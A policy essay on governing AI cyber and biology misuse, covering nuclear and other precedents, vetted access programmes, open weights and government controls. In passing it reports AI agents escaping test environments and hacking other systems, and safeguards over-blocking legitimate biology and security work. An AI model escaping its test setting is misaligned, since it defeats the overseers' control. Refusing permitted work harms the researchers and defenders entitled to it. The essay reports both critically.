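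Toner therefore wants society to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the period before a new ability spreads. Governments could help power companies improve their security, or pay for disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. Although she opposes permanent nonproliferation, she supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts so that preparations can start sooner.

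In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A persuasive email, for example, may be marketing or part of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". They think the main defences should be email filters, secure browsers and checks on biological materials. These also protect against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't all fail at once if someone leaks a model.

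That is a strong argument for building defences, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless, since the two can be used together. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. Existing defences would work against AI-enabled attacks, but if AI makes more people capable of an attack, those defences have to stop more attackers.

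Their wider theory also creates a difficulty. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology, so hospitals and power companies will presumably be just as slow to adopt AI for defence. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for this adoption and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. Restricting a few companies is much easier to order, which partly explains its appeal.

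### Can society adapt in time?

Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or if the buffer is too short. For cyberattacks, we can roughly compare the buffer with the time repairs take. Poireault reports that the estimated lag between the best models and open-weight ones on cyber tasks has shrunk to four to seven months. If maintainers take the full 90 days to repair a flaw and users then take the median 87 days to install the repair, half of the affected systems are still exposed after 177 days, or nearly six months. With Anthropic's new 30-day limit, it would be 117 days, or just under four months. Neither figure includes the time needed to find the flaw. Well-run organisations can therefore finish within the buffer, but many others won't.

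AI-enabled cyberattacks will hurt a lot of people, but they are probably survivable. Most cyberattacks are limited and recoverable, and other potential victims can learn from each one. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites around the year 2000, and that companies responded with better software rather than by restricting access to computers. Resilience should be the main policy for cyber, with short delays in releasing the strongest models and much more help for organisations that can't defend themselves. The main exception is an attack on many hospitals or power companies at once, which could do severe damage before anyone had learned from a smaller one.

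The argument that harm may come faster than society can adapt is much stronger for biology than for cyber. The first successful attack with a contagious germ could be catastrophic, so society can't count on smaller attacks to warn it. A year's delay might be long enough to stockpile respirators, but not to refit most public buildings or develop vaccines for whole families of viruses. Each month of delay therefore matters more in biology, and a narrow restriction on dangerous biological help also burdens ordinary users less. It makes sense to accept that burden even though the evidence that AI helps beginners in the laboratory is still weak.

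Delay helps little, though, unless people use the time to prepare. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens. Active Site's laboratory results suggest that the danger was less immediate than she feared and that governments had extra time. Yet the United States entered 2026 without compulsory screening of DNA synthesis orders, one of the cheapest preparations on her list.

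## What does the nuclear comparison get right, and which precedents fit better?

The best reason for a restriction that burdens ordinary users is the size of the disaster it might prevent. The nuclear comparison is fairly good for biological threats in this respect, but poor for cyberattacks.

### How the harms compare

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The lower figure comes from American military estimates of the 1940s, and the higher one from a re-examination in the 1970s. Covid-19 killed far more people. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. NotPetya, the Russian cyberattack of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, and nobody has confirmed a death from it.

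We can compare these very roughly by counting each death as a loss of $10 million, as in the earlier calculation about restrictions.

| Event | Deaths | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | $10 billion (economic damage) |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 | $1.1 to 2.1 trillion |
| Covid-19, 2020 and 2021 | 14.9 million | $149 trillion |

By this measure the two bombings were more than a hundred times as bad as NotPetya, and the pandemic was about 70 to 135 times as bad as the bombings. But a nuclear war could be far worse than the bombings of 1945. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. A pandemic would have to be far worse than Covid-19 to match that. Such a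 pandemic isn't impossible. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected, while Covid-19 killed roughly one in a hundred or fewer.

The pandemic figure shows how much harm a contagious germ can do once it spreads, but doesn't show that an attacker could make one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

Cyberattacks sometimes kill people. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The true total must be higher, because those hospitals also had other patients, but it is far below the toll of a nuclear bomb. The worst imaginable cyberattack might come closer in financial damage. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a hypothetical attack on the world's payment systems and estimated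 the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. No recorded attack has cost even a hundredth as much.

Amodei makes a similar distinction in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay. He thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. Whether AI misuse is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may therefore depend on whether the misuse is biological or cyber.

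### Can anyone undo a release?

Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, and some decisions about AI are equally final. Publishing a model's weights is in one respect more final than giving a country the bomb, because several countries have given up nuclear weapons, but nobody can collect every copy of a published model. Safeguards don't help much after publication either. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can remove them cheaply by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

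The developer of a hosted model can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did under the US export restrictions of June 2026, but users keep any output they already have, such as a working exploit.

An example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose a new model would bring its users $2 billion of benefits in its first year, but there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would lead to $500 billion of harm over that year. The expected harm is $10 billion, so publishing the weights is a bad bet. Now suppose the developer hosts the model instead, and would notice the misuse and withdraw the model after a month. If the harm is spread evenly over the year, the expected loss falls to about $0.8 billion, and the release is worthwhile. The model is the same in both cases. (The numbers are invented, and the developer might not notice in time.)

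The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists gaps in how the United Kingdom handles AI risks, and it treats evidence of safety before release, a power to stop a model, and stronger safeguards for irreversible release as separate matters.

Publishing a model is irreversible, but so is publishing a textbook, and hardly anyone objects to that. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the capability might be dangerous and the delay will produce better tests or better defences. It also matters less for hacking than for biology. A published model becomes less useful to attackers as people fix the flaws it can find. But a model that could really help someone make a contagious germ would stay dangerous until countries had vaccines and clean air to protect people from the germ.

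### Assessing the risk beforehand

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. But in 1954, American weapons designers misjudged how one form of lithium would behave in a hydrogen bomb. The test, called Castle Bravo, had a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

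AI developers are in a weaker position because no theory lets them calculate what a model will be able to do. They train it and then test it, and it may have abilities they never trained it for, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Testing before release is therefore more important than it was for bombs, but also less reliable, because a user with better software tools may get a model to do more than the testers did.

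Governments have accepted the principle faster than they have acted on it. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but taking part is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A Senate draft the following month would go further. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

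A legal requirement to pass a test is only as good as the test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that the plan for federal regulation OpenAI published in June relies on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. In biology, written tests and Active Site's laboratory trial gave very different impressions of the danger, so a regulator who had only one of those results could seriously overestimate or underestimate it.

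Waiting until just before release may also be too late. The Commons committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Unlike an aeroplane in a hangar, a model under test can do damage if its developer has connected it to the internet. In this respect AI is more like plutonium, which needs guarding long before anyone puts it in a weapon. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, add that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. So a good rule would make companies report what they find during development as well as in a final test.

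### Do rivals want the same thing?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little during the Cold War, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Klyman and Piliero, the Americans even shared with the Soviets the technology for *permissive action links*, coded locks that stop anyone without authorisation from using a warhead. Sharing it with an enemy made sense because a stolen Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too.

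Rival powers have already agreed on one measure aimed at private groups. In April 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network, China, Russia and the United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by *non-state actors*, such as terrorists, to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials involved. The laws it requires would cover a terrorist who made a biological weapon with AI's help. But the resolution long predates concerns about AI models, and it doesn't cover cyberattacks.

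The American and Chinese governments discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that, after a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

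None of these reported commitments requires either country to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists or criminals. The two governments could usefully warn each other about such a group through the incident channel, but a promise about military decisions concerns their own use of AI.

The shared interest still looks real. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese standards document from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that online dangers are spreading to the physical world. American officials say much the same. But hacking is a poor subject for a first agreement, because both governments do it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal companies' secrets through cyberattacks, a pledge Klyman and Piliero cite as a model for AI, but by 2018 American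 officials were accusing China of breaking it. A government can profit from breaking a promise like that but gains almost nothing by letting a cult make a plague, so an agreement on biological misuse has a better chance of lasting.

Amodei would instead start with a coalition of democracies that shares chips, coordinates its rules on AI risks and tracks terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons, while denying chips to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards. That may be the right approach to military rivalry, but Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and a coalition without China could do little to keep terrorists from downloading them.

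### Other precedents

Several other technologies have given private individuals great benefits along with some ability to cause harm. They differ in how many people have them, and therefore in how burdensome it is to restrict them.

| Precedent | Who holds the technology? | What do governments control? | What does denial cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Material, plants and exports | Almost nothing for private people |
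| Industrialisation | Nearly everyone | Particular weapons and dangerous goods | A great deal, unless the controls are narrow |
| Sector-by-sector rules | Businesses and their customers | How each industry uses the technology | Usually modest |
| Aviation | Manufacturers, airlines and pilots | Designs, maintenance and pilots' licences | Delay and expense |
| Dangerous germs | Registered laboratories | Listed germs, buildings and staff | Slower research for a few thousand people |

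In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company made nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy it. Patel answers that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI will change every part of the economy. By Thompson's reasoning, he argues, nineteenth-century governments would have been justified in seizing any factory. Industrialisation also produced bombers, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb, and free societies responded by regulating the weapons and leaving industry in private hands. Patel wants to treat AI the same way, by banning destructive uses that would also be unacceptable if a human did them, such as launching a cyberattack.

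Patel is right about the downsides of broad controls, and his fear that officials would abuse a powerful AI regulator is another reason for caution. But cyberattacks are already illegal almost everywhere, and another ban would do little to stop people who don't expect to be caught or don't care if they are.

The history of chemical weapons also supports going further than bans on use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical weapons in war, but countries kept making them and some kept using them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore regulates industry as well. It sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have, allows only small amounts of the worst ones, and provides for inspections of private chemical plants. Ordinary products such as fertiliser are still available to the people who need them. Taken as a whole,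 then, the industrial precedent favours narrow controls on a few dangerous things before anyone misuses them.

In a 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue for relying mainly on existing rules and institutions for particular industries. Governments could update consumer safety law, banking rules and weapons testing, which already apply to products that contain AI, instead of building an IAEA for AI. One of their reasons is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one transforms its position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance, like that of engines or electricity.

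This describes AI's value to an economy or an army well, but its value to an attacker less well. Once a model is good enough to get someone past the last obstacle to an attack, further improvement hardly matters, and an old model will do. Sector rules also miss people outside any regulated sector, such as a man with an AI agent in a rented flat. They work well for defence, though, where they could include compulsory screening by DNA suppliers and security standards for hospitals and power companies.

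Horowitz and Kahn name the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as one of their models. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that the drug is safe and effective, so Horowitz and Kahn may be closer to supporters of testing before release than their criticism of nuclear-style controls suggests.

### Testing models like aeroplanes

Amodei bases his proposal for the present on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft design before an airline can fly it, and which can ground the aircraft later. Under his plan, outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those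 four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents.

He had previously supported only *transparency laws*, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. He worried that detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He had seen from Anthropic's own voluntary rules that a company with a fixed list of requirements can spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and the cyber evidence supports this view. The biological evidence is thinner, but requiring a test is a much smaller step than banning a model.

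Aviation also shows where such a system can fail. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei would allow authorised private organisations to test AI models, so they would need to be independent of the companies whose models they test. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. They could shut down a hosted model too, probably faster, but not one whose weights have been published.

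The larger weakness is that aircraft certification deals with accidents rather than deliberate misuse. The aeroplanes that terrorists flew into buildings in 2001 were airworthy, so stricter engine inspections would not have prevented the attacks. Airlines responded by locking cockpit doors, and governments by checking passengers more carefully. Preventing AI misuse similarly requires one set of rules for the model and another for what its users can reach.

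Amodei doesn't say what test result would show that AI had come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", the point at which he might want stricter rules. A law based on his proposal should settle that in advance, because agreement will be much harder once a company has a valuable product waiting for approval. In the same essay he compares AI's effect on relations between countries with that of nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". He would thus treat AI like aeroplanes at home and more like bombs abroad. These positions are consistent, because keeping passengers safe is a different problem from facing a hostile army. However, Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that tighter chip controls would hold back.

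### Laboratories that keep dangerous germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a supplier of scientific samples. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, for lying on the order. Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of dangerous germs, and after the anthrax letters it extended the rules to possession.

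The resulting system, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers several dozen germs and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, store it securely, record who handles it, accept inspections and report any loss. The FBI checks each person who will have access. For the most dangerous germs, employers must also keep assessing whether staff remain suitable, a requirement the government added after the Ivins case. The rules exempt weakened strains that pose little danger, including the anthrax strain that Aum Shinrikyo released.

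This precedent fits AI-enabled biology better than the nuclear one does. The technology is in civilian hands and does a lot of good, and the state restricts only a short list of dangerous items. It checks people as well as buildings, but someone who studies only yeast doesn't need an FBI check. Klyman and Piliero suggest that companies assess advanced models in secure facilities, much as scientists must assess research that could make germs more dangerous.

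The system has failures and costs. In 2015 the US Army found that one of its laboratories in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax bacteria that it believed were dead to nearly 200 other laboratories. In 2010, Dias and colleagues compared research spending with published papers and estimated that work on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus had become two to five times as expensive per paper after the rules tightened. Some of that research was meant to protect people from those germs. Restricting biological help from AI could similarly slow defensive work, so the list of restricted tasks should be short.

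The program controls who holds a germ but leaves scientists free to read and write about it, whereas controls on an AI model restrict information and advice. Those AI controls fail once the model's weights are public, and society then has to rely on controlling the germs and the DNA.

### Hazard levels for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, combines nuclear and biological precedents. It names no author or organisation, and it is not publicly clear who issued it. It reads like a political platform, with appeals to courage and to Americans' ability to "do hard things", so its content is a better basis for judging it than the "decades of national security expertise" it invokes.

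Under the framework, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. One model is the Energy Department's scheme for nuclear facilities. An accident at a category 1 facility could cause serious harm beyond the site, one at a category 2 facility across the site, and one at a category 3 facility only close to the accident. The other model is laboratory biosafety levels, which run from 1, for harmless microbes, to 4, for deadly ones such as Ebola.

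Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear power stations. They would have full access to the models, but their authority would be limited to national security. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known dangers and could face penalties for hiding them.

The framework borrows from nuclear safety, the rules for running dangerous facilities, rather than from the effort to stop the bomb from spreading. Safety rules are the more useful precedent for a technology that private companies already run. Permanent examiners would also see a model while it was still in development, rather than only just before release. But the Energy Department can assign a building a category largely by adding up the radioactive material in it. There is no similar way to measure a model's danger, so the AI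 levels would depend on the same unfinished tests as Amodei's plan.

The framework also doesn't mention open-weight models. Examiners inside a company can check its locks and filters, but those don't protect anyone once the company publishes the weights. A hazard scale would need a level above which developers must not publish weights, and it would have to rest on better evidence than a written virology test.

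## Who should get access to the most dangerous AI capabilities?

Access to a nuclear weapon is nearly all or nothing, because whoever holds a working warhead and its codes can use it. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has more options. Customers never receive the model itself, so the developer can refuse any request. It can let the model help repair software but not break into it. It can give vetted users more capabilities, limit them to certain purposes, or give them access some months before everyone else. It can also change these rules later, unless it has published the model's weights.

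Nuclear technology has levels of access too, since a country can buy reactor fuel without being able to enrich uranium. But a government that already has plutonium doesn't have to ask its supplier again before making a bomb.

A developer's main difficulty is that the same request can come from very different people. For example, a small hospital's two-person security team might learn of a newly published flaw in the program that doctors use to log in from home. To find out whether attackers could use the flaw against the hospital's version, the team gives an AI model the program and asks for a working exploit to try on a spare machine. The same evening, an unidentified account sends the same request. Its owner might be a student, a consultant or a member of a ransomware gang, and the developer can't tell which from the text.

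### General release with safeguards

One option is to sell the model to everybody and block dangerous requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). *Classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content, monitored its use. If a request seemed to involve high-risk hacking or biology, an older and weaker model answered it instead.

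Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. It seems to have dealt with this by blocking far more than it wanted to. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

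In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. People could now get the stronger model's help with symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's example of the useful research such a block can hinder is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A request for help with that research would have looked a lot like a request for help with a poison.

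Outside the blocked fields, users seem to lose very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, the current version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But an average like this doesn't show how the loss varies between users. The safeguards may block most of a virologist's work even if an astronomer never notices them.

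Under this option, the hospital and the stranger can both ask the model to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts, but neither gets the exploit. The hospital can often manage without it, because it can install the repair without proof that the flaw is dangerous. Proof would still help it decide whether to shut off remote logins tonight or wait for the weekend. The gang loses more than the hospital does, unless it can use another model.

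### Vetted access

*Vetted access* means giving a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI launched such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added higher levels for people who could show that they defend computer systems, and TestingCatalog reported an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Government testers in the United States and Britain also received the new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK.

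The programme now belongs to a larger one called Daybreak, which has had two levels since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This level removes the filters around the general-purpose model, which can block legitimate work such as analysing malicious software or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research. Applicants for either level go through identity checks, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. Since September, individuals have also had to use hardware security keys.

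Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Deciding who gets Red access therefore matters most for preventing misuse.

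Anthropic relaunched its own scheme in October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security teams can apply for whichever of three tiers suits them. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
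|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised practice attacks and writing exploits | Authorised practice attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

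An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations also confirm that staff use a second proof of identity at login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. This rule is sensible because the activist who attacked European political parties used keys stolen from paying customers.

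Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and proof of competence. For example, a small testing firm without formal accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together. Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and destroying data on a large scale, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its discretion.

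Vetted access for biology started later, and less about it is public. In August, professional biologists still could not get exemptions from Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets researchers apply to use its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards on biology. Approval for security work doesn't count towards it, so a penetration tester with the highest cyber clearance still faces the ordinary restrictions on virology. A company that hosts a model can easily separate access by subject in this way, though doing so would make no sense for a physical weapon.

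The hospital would probably qualify for Defense Access and could start work within days. That tier covers checking whether the flaw is real, but writing a full exploit requires Red Team Access, and a team of two would struggle to supply the evidence needed to get it. The hospital could hire an approved testing firm instead, but it would then receive only the firm's finished report. Small organisations may also end up giving access to staff who don't need it. If the hospital has one of Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user on the plan, including the accounts department.

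The stranger now has to show a passport and explain himself. He might still get Defense Access with a plausible story, because independent researchers are eligible. But Anthropic could connect his requests to his name, which restores some of the deterrence that is lost when nobody knows who the attacker is.

### Defenders first

A developer can also give a new model to selected defenders first, so they have time to fix their software. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, plus $4 million for open-source security groups.

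In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Members moved to the Specialized Access tier in October.

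Defenders had a fairly short head start. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Glasswing, less than the 90 days usually allowed for repairing a flaw. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using most of its hacking ability, which made the effective head start longer, but only as long as the safeguards worked and no other developer released an equally strong model without them.

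Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, and OpenAI's experience suggests that expert help matters as much as access. In its Patch the Planet project, OpenAI pairs its models with reviewers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who check the findings and test the repairs before maintainers see them. Overworked volunteer maintainers would surely rather receive a tested repair than another report of a flaw. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects, with 661 repairs written and 458 accepted. The accepted repairs equal about 24% of the findings, whereas Anthropic's figure for open-source software in November was below 2%. However, the companies may count findings differently, and Anthropic's list covers far more projects.

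The hospital would not be among the first partners, because an attack on it would affect thousands of people rather than 100 million. It could still benefit if the company that makes its login program is a partner, finds the flaw and sends out an update. The stranger gets nothing unless he works for a partner. This option's great advantage is that it helps the hospital and not the stranger without anyone having to check either. But the hospital still has to install the update, and it can't ask the model about software that only it uses. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access in June, which would be 0.2% of even 100,000.

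### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer may decide that nobody outside the company should use a model yet. In August OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The delay gave the company time to work on safeguards and prevented outsiders from misusing the model in the meantime.

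A model kept for internal use can still cause harm, because its developer may lose control of it or fail to prevent its theft. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, not after a release. When a model is kept internal, the public also knows less about what it can do, and only the company benefits from its help with research and programming.

A model that its developer uses only internally helps neither the hospital nor the stranger. That may be fine for the hospital for a while, since it is no easier to attack than before. But if another company releases an equally capable model six months later and nobody has used the delay to repair software, the hospital will be as exposed as if there had been no delay. Internal use makes most sense for a few weeks of testing, after which defenders should get the model.

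### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release permanently gives everyone the model's full abilities, for any purpose. The hospital could run the model on its own computers without sending data to anybody, and no company or government could cut off its access. The hospital could also remove the safeguards and get the exploit without filling in a form.

The stranger could do all of this too. A server able to run a very large model would cost about $320,000 at the chip price assumed earlier (8 × $40,000), which is a lot for a small hospital but not for a successful ransomware gang. Either could rent a server instead, or run a smaller model on a gaming computer. So open weights favour whoever has the staff to use them, which isn't necessarily the side with less money. A hospital with two security people may well fall behind a gang that attacks computers full-time.

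Most models lack dangerous abilities, and there are strong reasons to publish their weights. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the developer should publish the weights only after defenders have had time to use the model and repair the vulnerabilities it finds. A developer that starts with vetted access can still publish the weights a year later, but it can't return to vetting users once the weights are public.

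### Governments step in

In 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use particular models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

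The controls cut off foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, according to a caption to Sherman's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can hardly obey such a rule without cutting off everyone. The government lifted the controls, and the models returned on 1 July. According to Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, while Fable 5 was to return worldwide. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

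Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That is a fair description of the effect, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best model three days after launch will want Washington's approval for its own next release, even if the order calls the process voluntary. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, and developers need all three to plan a release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

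By helping to review applications for Specialized Access, the government goes beyond deciding which models a company may release and helps decide which customers may use them. There is a good case for government review when a customer wants to test attacks on a power grid, because officials may know things about the applicant that Anthropic doesn't. It would be much harder to justify for a hospital or a biology student.

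Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU can keep a dangerous model off the market but may have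 little power over one that a company is still testing.

### What restriction costs

Restrictions have frustrated many of the defenders they should protect. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns even approved users that its safeguards may block some permitted work. A refusal is a nuisance during a routine check but could be serious when a team is trying to remove an intruder.

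Large companies have had an advantage from the start. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, and Axios called the AI companies a new power centre in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with early access can build products that its competitors can't match. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, while other companies can't yet get approval to sell products that let customers prompt the restricted models directly. The rule has a decent safety reason, since customers of such a product could avoid Anthropic's checks, but the company that profits from the rule shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is necessary.

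Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million *tokens* (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for state and local governments, critical-infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This could help the small hospital a great deal if someone there has time to apply.

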